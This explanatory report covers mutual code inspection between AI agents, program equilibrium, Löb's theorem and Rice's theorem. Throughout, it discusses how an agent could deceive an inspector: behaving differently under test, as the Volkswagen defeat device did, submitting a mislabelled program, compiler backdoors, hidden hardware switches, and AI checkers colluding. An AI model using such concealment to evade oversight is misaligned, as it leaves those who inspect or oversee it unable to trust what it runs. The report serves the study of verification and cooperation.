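# The Gap Between an Inspected Program and the Physical System Actually Running

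## What reading another agent's code is meant to prove

In mutual inspection, two agents examine each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. The idea comes mainly from game theory and from writing about advanced artificial intelligence. The agents are computer programs, or machines that run them, and they often have no court or government to turn to if a deal goes wrong. Inspection is appealing because another party can read a program, unlike a person's intentions. But each agent reads only a text, and whether the other keeps the agreement depends on a physical system with chips, wiring and engines.

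In the example used throughout, two agents, A and B, both have an interest in a region of space between them. Each would lose more by fighting over the region than it is worth, so they agree to send nothing in. But each would still do best by secretly moving in while the other stayed out. To reassure B, A hands over a program, S, and claims that S decides where all of A's probes go. B reads S and finds that it compares every planned course with the region's boundary and discards any course that crosses it. B wanted to know about the probes, but reading S has only told B about the program.

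### Promises, track records and code

A's promise alone gives B little assurance, because A would make the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on the shared systems that AI agents will need, lists the inability to commit credibly as one of the key reasons rational actors sometimes fail to reach cooperative outcomes. People get around this with escrow payments and legal contracts. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) note that humans have long cooperated without knowing one another's intentions, because whoever breaks a contract may be held liable. They doubt that this carries over to AI agents. The law does not generally recognise an agent as a person who must answer for a breach, and a legal duty alone would not give the agent a reason to care. A and B are in a worse position still, because there is no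 court above them.

A's record of staying out of a hundred worthless regions is weak evidence that it would stay out of a valuable one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, contrasts reputation, which shows what an agent has done, with readable code, which might, in theory, allow others to predict what it will do. The appeal of code is that B can read S to try to work out how it would respond to a situation that has never arisen.

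Humans have no equivalent of reading another agent's code, as Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two people playing a game have at best a vague model of each other's brains, but the owner of an AI system can say "this is the source code that I'm deploying". Game theorists have built a theory of program equilibrium on that possibility. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs, each able to read the other, such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. The theory assumes that the owner's statement is true. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), for instance, each agent has a valid copy of its own source code by definition. Between A and B, the validity of that copy is in dispute.

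### Why watching is not enough

B might ignore the code and test A's machines instead. The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a good reason to doubt that this would prove much. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes about 590,000 diesel vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016, whose software turned the full emissions controls on only during the official test. On the road, some emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

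The test was easy to recognise because it was standardised and public. Regulators place the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and drive it through a fixed sequence of speeds. The main American urban cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, analysed the software in the engine control unit, the computer that reads an engine's sensors and sets its valves and fuel injectors. If temperatures and air pressure were within a certain range when the engine started, the software treated the drive as a possible test. It then ran checks that could rule a test out. From 2007 the most elaborate check compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. The software stored an upper and a lower curve for each of several test cycles, and an ordinary drive would eventually leave the band between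 them. Once the car had left every band, the software switched to its dirtier road settings. Some versions from late 2014 also checked whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees, which is seldom necessary on rollers.

The test detection did not have to be accurate in both directions. If the car misclassified a drive to the shops as a test, it would run clean for a while. Only misclassifying a test as an ordinary drive would have exposed the manufacturer, and the design was heavily biased against that error.

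Volkswagen was caught partly through observation, but in conditions its software did not recognize as a test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that a West Virginia University team, commissioned by the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from three European diesels in real-world driving. Puzzling differences between the road and laboratory results led to the questions that exposed the scheme. This offers B limited comfort, because Volkswagen's cars broke the rules every day on public roads, while A needs to break the agreement only once, perhaps when B can no longer respond. If A's software complies until then, no earlier observation, announced or secret, will show anything wrong.

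Reading the software worked much better. Contag and colleagues built a tool that searched firmware (the software stored inside a device) for the telltale curves. It flagged 406 of the more than 900 files examined, averaging less than two minutes per file. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," Kirill Levchenko, a member of the team, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*.

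This is probably the best real example of what code inspection can do, but it has two weaknesses that matter for B. First, the tool was built to detect a trick that the researchers had already worked out by hand, and it could not yet automatically detect a different, timer-based device that they found in a Fiat. Second, the researchers were reading files, which are evidence about a car on the road only if the car is running them. Some files came from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and others from car-tuning enthusiasts, and the researchers concede that they could not be absolutely certain the accompanying documentation was authentic, although they checked key parts of it against the code. There was little reason to doubt that cars ran Volkswagen's repair files, because the files were incriminating, but B has good reason to doubt that A is running a clean file that A chose for B to read.

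### From the text to the act

Several things stand between S and a probe. S is source code, the text that people or agents write and read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the set of machine instructions that a chip called the processor runs. The processor sends signals to actuators, the parts that act on the world, such as a fuel injector in a diesel car or an engine on one of A's probes. Hardware means all the physical parts, including the memory that holds the binary and the sensors that supply its data.

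Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe a similar chain using a self-driving car that must stop at stop signs. The owner's intention becomes a program, which takes in camera images and outputs a signal to stop. They note that the owner may doubt that the program reflects the intention, that it is running on the right inputs, or that the output really came from that program and those inputs. They use the term "computational integrity" for the assurance that a machine ran the program it is said to have run. They add that it is not uncommon for an organisation to claim to run one program while others suspect it of running another.

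Treating S as a readable set of rules is a simplification. Marcellino, in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, objects that the "source code" of a superintelligence is likely to be a neural network, a huge array of numbers adjusted by training, and that proving anything about it may not be computationally feasible. One reply is that far more advanced systems may not be built that way. The Volkswagen software had a smaller version of the same problem. Bosch, the supplier, appears to have written all the code, and the carmaker only set its constants. In 73 of the 406 flagged files, those constants left every test-recognising curve switched off. Someone who read the code without the constants could not have told whether the cheat was active. So S has to mean everything that determines the program's behaviour, including any numbers it contains, whether or not B can understand them.

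### Five claims

If B is to rely on A because of what it has read, it must establish five claims:

1. S behaves as promised, keeping A's probes out of the region in every situation that can arise.
2. The binary on A's machines matches S.
3. The hardware executes that binary.
4. This continues for as long as the agreement is supposed to last.
5. Nothing else under A's control acts against the agreement.

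Any one of these can be false while the other four are true. For example, the claim about S's behaviour would be false if S stored the boundary of the region as a list of fixed coordinates. Stars drift, and the region that A and B had in mind drifts with them, so S would eventually approve a course straight through it, even though A's machines had done exactly what S prescribes. A may not have intended the fault, but it could also have deliberately written in an exception obscure enough for B to overlook.

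Even if S is flawless, A could compile a slightly different text and install the result, or the compiler could insert an exception that appears nowhere in the source, as Ken Thompson showed in 1984. In either case, B would not know what program the machine is running, despite having read S correctly.

Even if every bit of the binary is correct, the processor may contain an extra circuit that skips the boundary check when it receives one rare pattern of data. Someone could also tamper with the position sensor, so that the program would compute correctly from a false location and send a probe into the region while recording it as outside.

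An inspection can also become outdated. B might check everything and find it in order, only for A to load a new program a month later. If S accepts updates from A, the flaw is in S, and B could have found it by reading S. But if A opens the case and swaps the memory, B could not have foreseen this by reading S.

The last possibility is that S runs unmodified forever on the machine B examined, while A launches probes from a second machine that B doesn't know about. Examining the first machine more closely would not help, because nothing is wrong with it.

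One way to shorten the list is to stop inspecting the agent. In the design that Ciliberto and colleagues propose, an agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which performs a requested action only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the action complies with the contract. The agent's own code no longer matters, but the parties must still satisfy themselves that the Airlock's published software is the software actually running, and that its description of what each action does is true of the world. Ciliberto and colleagues state these assumptions, which are why they distinguish compliance with the contract from safety in the world. The design also requires that the agent have no channel to the outside except through the Airlock. That is a reasonable requirement for a hired travel agent, but A owns its engines, and whether it has other channels is a good part of what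 B was trying to find out.

### How sure B has to be

It is hard for a running system to show another what code it is running now, and harder to show what it will run next year. In principle, B can learn what A is executing by inference from observations, as it learns other empirical facts. B might attach instruments to A's processor, copy the contents of its memory, reconstruct the program from the copy and then prove what follows from running it.

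This answer seems right, and it removes the suspicion that the task is inherently impossible. It also makes the task an empirical one. B needs grounds for thinking that the processor on the bench is the one that steers the probes, that A has not tampered with the instruments, and that the memory will hold the same contents tomorrow. If A is spread over thousands of machines, there may be no single box to open. B can prove claims about S because S is a text with a definite meaning, but B can have only evidence about A's machines, and that leaves some doubt.

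B can have reason to accept an agreement without being certain that A will keep it. Suppose that, compared with refusing, B gains G if both sides keep the agreement and loses L if only B keeps it. If A keeps it with probability p, B should accept when pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p > L/(G + L). If the loss is three times the gain, B breaks even at 75% confidence. If the loss is 99 times the gain, B needs more than 99% confidence.

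B can be much less sure of all five claims together than of each one. If B is 95% sure of each claim and the possible failures are independent, the probability that all five hold is about 77%. Without independence, B can conclude only that the probability is at least 75%, because in the worst case the five 5% risks add up. At 99% for each claim, the total is about 95% either way. That would be enough for a modest bargain, but relying on it would be reckless where a betrayal could destroy B.

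Even these sums are too favorable to B, since they apply only if failures are accidental. A dishonest A will focus on whichever claim B has checked least well, so near-certainty about S does not make up for ignorance about A's other machines. However, B only needs to make cheating take more resources than the region is worth to A. Airport security works in roughly this way. A clever enough smuggler could get through, but nearly everyone finds it easier to leave the contraband at home. The comparison is weakest where A is much more capable than B, because airport staff know most of the methods they have to guard against, while B may have no idea what A's concealment would look like or how many resources it would take.

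## What the game theory of code-reading agents assumes

The bargain between A and B is close to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of two players who would both gain from cooperating but are each tempted to cheat. Each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Here, cooperating means staying out of the region and defecting means moving in. The traditional payoffs are T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 each for mutual cooperation, P = 1 each for mutual defection, and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector (this S is unrelated to A's program S). *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses these numbers in experiments with language models. They fit the region only if each agent would rather fight over it than stay out while the other moves in, perhaps because whoever held the region could later use it against the other.

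Whatever B does, A does better by defecting. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true of B, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Both get 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A might have a reason to cooperate if B's choice depended on A's, but in this game it doesn't.

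### Programs that recognise a copy of themselves

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs its player's action, so each player's action can depend on the other's code. Program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

CliqueBot is the simplest program that achieves cooperation this way. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. A program can contain a description of itself without becoming infinitely long, through a technique called quining. If A and B both submit CliqueBot, the programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's CliqueBot defects and A gets at most 1. The name comes from *Robust Cooperation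 in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which traces the idea to two papers from the 1980s.

Tennenholtz showed that the same method supports many other outcomes. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate his result in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, players can reach any payoffs that their independent choices could produce, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and code-reading makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Fortnow (2008) points out in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that Tennenholtz's programs were also "loop-free", so every program was certain to finish and return an answer.

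CliqueBot appeals to a suspicious inspector because it only has to compare two texts, without working out what the other program would do. But it rejects nearly every other program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds a comment, a note to human readers that has no effect on what the program does. The original then defects against the annotated version. Two agents that developed light years apart are unlikely to have written identical code.

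### Programs that look for a proof

A more flexible program, DupocBot (short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate with it. It searches all strings of up to k characters for a valid proof of this, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The FairBot that Barasz and colleagues analyse works the same way but has no limit on proof length. The proofs are written in a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is enough because numbers can encode any program.

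DupocBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too, so no opponent can exploit it as long as the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. This guarantee is much stronger than a good track record, and it holds even if the two programs differ in author, style or programming language.

When DupocBot meets its own copy, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. This is not obvious, because each program cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. It seems that any such proof would have to contain a proof about a proof, and so on without end, which could not fit in k characters. Both searches would then fail, and both programs would defect. According to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, around 95% of some 100 computer science students and faculty members predicted mutual defection after a few minutes' discussion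 in small groups.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. If the system can prove "if X has a proof in the system, then X is true" for some statement X, then it can prove X. A consistent system can therefore prove that conditional only for statements it can prove anyway. This may seem surprising, since one would expect a sensible system to prove it for every statement.

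Let X be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If X has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. This follows from DupocBot's few lines of code, so the formal system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true". Löb's theorem then implies that the system can also prove X. DupocBot only checks proofs of up to k characters, so the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which the mathematician Andrew Critch supplied.

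The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the infinite regress by using a single sentence that refers to itself. This sentence, Ψ, is "If this sentence has a proof, the two programs will cooperate." In symbols, Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → C, where □ means "there is a proof that" and C means "the programs cooperate".

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ itself gives a proof that the programs cooperate.
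2. If there is a proof that the programs cooperate, they will find it and cooperate, because that is how their code works.
3. So if Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate. But this is exactly what Ψ asserts, so steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by step 3 the programs cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots don't have to be identical to cooperate. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even search for proofs in certain different formal systems.

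The result also does not depend on the programs cooperating by default. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. By the same theorem, two CupodBots with large enough k defect against each other, because for them a proof of defection is self-fulfilling.

### Programs that run each other

Proof-based programs have a practical weakness because, as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Rice's theorem sets a more general limit on what anyone can work out from code. The alternative is to run the other program and see what it does. If two programs just ran each other, neither would finish, so in *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) looked for an approach that would be as easy to run as exact copying but harder to break.

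Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, one simulates the other, which simulates the first, until one of them happens to cooperate outright and the answer passes back up the chain. With ε at 5%, the chain is about 20 programs long on average. The probability has to be small because an unconditional defector profits whenever the program cooperates outright. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld proves that the ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based DupocBot cooperate with each other.

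Simulation is a form of testing, and the Volkswagen software passed its tests by recognising them. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem in their own design by giving a simulated program the same kind of input it would get in the real game, so it cannot tell the two apart. But B would still be running A's code on B's own computer, and would learn nothing about A's computer.

### One symbol for two things

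In all of these results, the program that a player reads is by definition the program that acts. Oesterheld defines player i's payoff as

uᵢ(prog₁(prog₂), prog₂(prog₁)).

The expression prog₁(prog₂) is what the first program does after reading the second, and prog₂(prog₁) is what the second does after reading the first. The symbol prog₁ therefore stands for both the text that the second player's program reads and whatever produces the first player's action, so the notation cannot express a case in which the two differ.

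The assumption is easier to see in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, where the agents are Python functions, each with a separate label, "source", that holds its text. When two agents play, each receives the other's label. The paper stipulates that this label is accurate, but Python does nothing to enforce that. Suppose A submits a function that always defects and labels it with the text of DupocBot. B submits a correctly labelled DupocBot, which reads A's label, finds a valid proof that a program with this text will cooperate, and cooperates. A's function defects, so A gets 5 and B gets 0. The guarantee that nobody can exploit DupocBot fails because B's proof is about the text on A's label, and a different function ran.

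CliqueBot would fail in the same way, because the false label would match its own code exactly. The ε-grounded FairBot would also fail. A cleverer program would not help B, because it could learn about A only through the label.

The theory's assumption is still reasonable if a neutral computer collects both programs and runs them, or if the players are companies whose software a trusted host operates. A and B have no such host. They could try to build one, and Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, has claimed that merging into a shared machine is equal in power to reading each other's code.

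### Programs that see only part of each other

Until recently the theory mostly dealt with two cases, one where players see each other's code completely and one where they see none of it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study the cases in between in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Their worry is the opposite of B's, because they are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check one another and might collude instead. The same mathematics applies whether cooperation is the goal or the danger.

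Duclaux and colleagues start with full transparency and settle what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. In their formal system, swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns either program into the other and turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions, and since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, DupocBot must be the one that defects. They also correct an error in the earlier literature about DIMCID, a short program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. DIMCID was thought to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but they prove that it defects against everything when k is large enough. Since specialists can misjudge a program of half a dozen lines, B should be modest about its reading of S.

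In the model of partial transparency, players choose programs from a fixed, finite set. Each program receives a belief instead of the other player's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the other player might have submitted. A transparency map determines this belief from the program the other player actually submitted. Under full transparency, the map assigns probability 1 to that program. Under no transparency, it produces the same belief whatever the other player submits.

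A program also needs a rule for acting on a belief. In the rule that Duclaux and colleagues use, the program adds up the probabilities of the listed programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, the caution parameter. Suppose a version of DupocBot assigns probability 0.7 to facing another DupocBot and 0.3 to facing an unconditional defector. It cooperates if α is 0.6 and defects if α is 0.8. This version is no longer safe from exploitation, because it may cooperate when the real opponent is the defector.

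A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what it does without changing what the other player sees. More exactly, take any program π that the player might submit, any belief μ that its program might receive, and any action x. There must be some program ρ in the permitted set such that

1. the other player's program receives the same belief whether the player submits π or ρ, and
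2. ρ plays x when it receives μ.

A program equilibrium is pure if neither player picks its program at random. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, suppose A and B are in a pure program equilibrium where both cooperate, although A would get more by defecting. By the definition, there is a program that B can't distinguish from A's but that defects when given the belief A's program receives. If A submits it, B's program gets the same input as before and still cooperates, so A gets 5 instead of 3, and the original pair wasn't an equilibrium. The same argument rules out any action by either player that isn't a best reply to the other's. Conversely, two programs that ignore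 their input and always play their parts in a Nash equilibrium are also a program equilibrium, since neither player can change what the other does by submitting a different program.

Duclaux and colleagues mention black-box testing as an example. If B sees only how A's program behaves on a set of test inputs, A can change the program's behaviour on every other input without B noticing, as Volkswagen did on the road.

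### How much transparency cooperation needs

The theorem covers the case in which a player can hide every change. Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments to see what happens when it can hide only some. They used eight programs and a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, in the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two of the programs each take a fixed action, two are DupocBot and CupodBot, and four run their opponent against simple programs and respond to what it does. TitForTatBot, for instance, treats its opponent as the opponent treats an unconditional cooperator. They used Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, to establish the outcome of each pairing, although two outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be.

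Under full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups: one with full cooperation, one with full defection, and a single equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players chose DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9, and no other program appeared in all of them. To see which equilibrium players might reach, the researchers simulated populations in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the average. All 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations ended in full cooperation.

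They then limited what the programs could see of each other in two ways. The behavioural signal made it hard to distinguish opponents that act alike, and the syntactic signal did the same for opponents whose code looks alike. The transparency level t is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits, so at t = 0.5 the signal removes an average of one and a half bits. The researchers raised t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium for each level of caution.

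| Caution α | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and the behavioural signal, every equilibrium is mutual defection at t = 0.47, but at t = 0.48 every simulated population reaches full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they keep cycling. Programs that require certainty cooperate only under full transparency.

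These numbers shouldn't be carried over to other settings, because they come from eight programs that the researchers chose and depend on one of two possible answers to the unsolved problem. Under the other answer, about 96% of populations still reach full cooperation at full transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold for each level of caution. More important for B, the signals are blurry, but the researchers compute them from the program that will really run, and nobody in the experiments tries to make a defector look like DupocBot.

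### Hardware that can depart from the code

The following application of Duclaux and colleagues' theorem to hardware is the report author's own. Suppose A submits a whole machine, consisting of the text S and a hidden switch. The hardware does what S prescribes when the switch is in one position and the opposite when it is in the other. B can read all of S but can't see the switch.

A can then deviate without being detected. Whatever text A shows and whatever it learns about B, one of the switch's two positions produces the action A wants, and B sees the same thing in both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is enough to prevent cooperation, even if B has no switch of its own. By A's half of the proof, A must defect in any pure equilibrium, since defecting is its best reply to anything B does. B can always secure at least 1 by defecting, so it will not accept the 0 it would get by cooperating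 alone. Both therefore defect, as they would if neither could read anything, even though B is open.

This can happen even when B knows nearly everything about A. Suppose A could have chosen any of about a million texts, which is 20 bits of uncertainty, and the switch adds one more. Reading S removes 20 of those 21 bits. On the scale used in the experiments, that is a transparency of 0.95, enough for full cooperation at any of the tested levels of caution short of certainty. But the remaining bit determines what A does, so how much B knows about A matters less than whether A could cheat without changing anything B knows.

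The conclusion depends on strong conditions. The switch must leave no trace, it must use none of A's resources, and A must care only about the payoffs in the table. In practice, A might need substantial resources to build a machine that secretly disobeys its own program, and B might have some chance of finding the switch. The theorem also leaves out equilibria in which players choose their programs at random.

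### Two thresholds

Suppose B examines A's machine before committing itself and would notice a mismatch between the hardware and S with probability q. If B finds one, it defects, and A gets 1. If B misses it, B cooperates and A gets 5. On average, cheating gives A

5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q.

A gets 3 by being honest, so A gains nothing by cheating when q, the probability that B's inspection detects a mismatch, is at least 1/2. The inspection can therefore miss nearly half of all mismatches and still deter A, which is much more encouraging than the theorem.

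The figure of one half depends on the payoffs. In general, q must be at least (T − R)/(T − P). If the region were worth 100 to a successful cheat instead of 5, B would have to catch 98% of mismatches. False alarms also raise the threshold, because they make honesty less rewarding. If B wrongly accuses an honest A 10% of the time and then moves in, honesty is worth only 2.7 to A, and q must be at least 0.575. B must also find the mismatch before A's probes arrive, because finding it later doesn't reduce what A gains in this game.

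B's decision follows the break-even rule given earlier. Let p be B's confidence that the program that A has shown is the one running, and suppose that this program cooperates if B does and defects if B does. Cooperating then gives B 3p on average and defecting gives it 1, so cooperating is worthwhile when p is at least 1/3. With these payoffs B can be quite trusting, because if A betrays it, B loses only the 1 it would have got by defecting.

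If betrayal costs B 1,000 instead of leaving it with 0, cooperation is worthwhile only when

3p − 1,000(1 − p) ≥ 1,

which requires p to be at least 1,001/1,003, or about 0.998. If B's doubt is spread evenly over the five claims and the possible failures are independent, B can afford about one chance in 2,500 that any given claim is false.

An inspection good enough to deter A may thus be far too weak for B to rely on. B could conclude that A has been deterred if it were certain of A's payoffs, but it may have misjudged how much A wants the region. Suppose B starts 90% confident that A's machine matches S. If an inspection that catches half of all mismatches finds nothing, B's confidence rises to about 95%. To reach 99.8%, B would need an inspection that catches just over 98% of mismatches, and it would have to know that the inspection was that good on hardware that A designed.

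## Whether behaviour can be worked out from code

The first of B's five claims is that S keeps A's probes out of the region in every situation that can arise. B can ignore A's hardware here, because the claim is only about S's code. But S may run for centuries on sensor readings that nobody can list in advance, and B needs to know how S would respond to any of them. The best-known mathematical result on this kind of question is negative.

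### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. If two programs always give the same outputs for the same inputs, either both have such a property or neither does. The theorem applies to whether S ever sends a probe into the region, because this is a question about behaviour, and some programs do so while others don't. It doesn't apply to whether S contains the word "boundary", which a simple search of its text can answer.

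The usual proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves this for every program and input. Suppose such an algorithm existed, and call it Halts. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses Halts to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, either answer from Halts is wrong, so Halts can't exist.

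Now suppose B had a procedure, Safe, that could read any program and always answer correctly whether it never enters the region.

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, W, which simulates T running on I, with T's outputs disconnected from the engines. If the simulation ends, W sends a probe into the region.
3. If T stops on I, W enters the region. If T runs forever, W never gets to its last instruction and never enters.
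4. So Safe answers "never enters" about W exactly when T runs forever on I.

Safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument does not require running W. The same construction works for any other property the theorem covers. A program that never outputs anything either has the property or lacks it, and W's last instruction can start any program for which the opposite is true.

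### One program instead of all programs

The theorem rules out any single procedure that is right about every program, but B only has to be right about S. Rice conceded this: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." If S had one line, telling every probe to stay where it is, B could see that S complies without a general method.

Even in the general case, a breach is easier to confirm than compliance. Rice describes a program by the set of numbers it can output. Suppose each command to a probe has a number, and k is the command to enter the region. B can run the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and if it can output k, B will find out in a finite time. Rice's results imply that no procedure can eventually confirm every compliant program without ever confirming one that outputs k.

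This also limits what can be proved. A computer can list all the valid proofs in a formal system. If every compliant program had a proof of its compliance, searching the list would eventually confirm every compliant program, which Rice's results rule out. So any sound formal system leaves some compliant programs without a proof, and if B requires a proof, it will reject some harmless agents. A can avoid being rejected by writing S so that its compliance can be proved.

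### Limits on time, memory and language

Agreeing that S must make each decision within a fixed time would help A and B less than it seems. Rice showed that his result holds even if B only has to judge programs that finish on every input, or only the primitive recursive ones, whose loops all have a limit set before they start. To see why, suppose W works in ticks. At each tick it simulates one more step of T, and it sends in a probe if T has just stopped. Every tick finishes quickly, but working out whether any tick ever sends a probe would require solving the halting problem.

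Limiting both the whole run and the inputs does make the question decidable, because B could try every case. But even if S receives only 100 bits of sensor data over its lifetime, there are 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. At a billion billion cases a second, B would need about 40,000 years to try them all.

A machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. If it runs for 2^n steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself forever. B could therefore settle the matter by running it for that long. Every real machine has finite memory, so strictly speaking Rice's theorem doesn't apply to any of A's computers. But this method is impractical even for a tiny memory. 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text, give about 2 × 10^90 states, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Engineers do check finite systems with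 a technique called model checking, but they depend on regularities that let them treat huge numbers of states together.

Restricting the language works better, provided the restriction concerns the property B cares about. Suppose A must write S in a language with only one command for moving a probe, and that command rejects any course that crosses the boundary. No program in the language can then send a probe across the boundary, however complicated the program is, so B only has to check that one command. Some ordinary programming languages prevent certain errors in a similar way. However, the language also excludes harmless programs, such as one that moves probes by another safe method.

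### Proofs supplied by the party that wants trust

A can find the proof for B, which makes sense because A understands S better than B does. In proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in his doctoral thesis, the supplier of a program also provides a proof that it meets a stated requirement, and the recipient runs a proof checker before using the program. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by one of Necula's former students, applies the idea to AI agents that want to exchange code without trusting each other. Checking a proof is fairly easy, even though finding one may be intractable. The checker confirms that each step of the proof correctly applies one of a fixed list of rules.

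A short proof can cover an endless run. Suppose that S keeps a queue of approved courses and sends probes only along courses in the queue. The proof could go as follows:

1. When S starts, the queue is empty, so it contains no course that crosses the boundary.
2. Only one instruction in S can add a course to the queue, and it runs just after a test that discards any course crossing the boundary. So if the queue is clean before a step, it is clean after it.
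3. The queue is therefore clean after any number of steps, and S never sends a probe across the boundary.

For the second step, A must also show that no other part of S can overwrite the memory that holds the queue. This is memory safety, which most early work on proof-carrying code aimed to guarantee. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* distinguishes it from functional correctness, which specifies exactly what a program must compute and takes much more work to prove.

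B would learn much less from a digital signature, the usual safeguard when people share software. It can show that S really came from A, but B never doubted that. The essay cites the event-stream incident, in which a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and added a vulnerability that appeared only in narrow circumstances related to bitcoin. Knowing who had published the package didn't protect its users. Another safeguard is to run shared code in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access, but a sandbox can often only stop a program that misbehaves, and B isn't the one running S.

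### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the halting problem to argue that nobody could reliably keep a superintelligent machine from doing harm. Their concern is human control of AI, but if they are right, B's inspection of A would seem equally hopeless. The argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which is the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result.
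2. To contain it, a control procedure must stop R when R would harm humans and allow it to run otherwise. So the procedure needs a function Harm(R, D) that always answers correctly, and that can do so without causing the harm.
3. Harm can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues consider a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then harms humans. It does harm exactly when T stops, so Harm would solve the halting problem.
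4. A superintelligence must be able to simulate any other program, its input can include anything such a simulation might need, and its language contains at least one instruction that harms humans.
5. The containment problem is therefore incomputable.

The third step is sound, and it is essentially the proof about W. The problem is the move from all programs to the particular machine somebody has built. A machine that can simulate every program can still be provably harmless, for instance if it prints the results and has no connection to anything else. The conclusion follows only if the simulated programs can also reach the harmful instruction. A could let its mind run any program but require every engine command to pass through a few lines of code that check the boundary.

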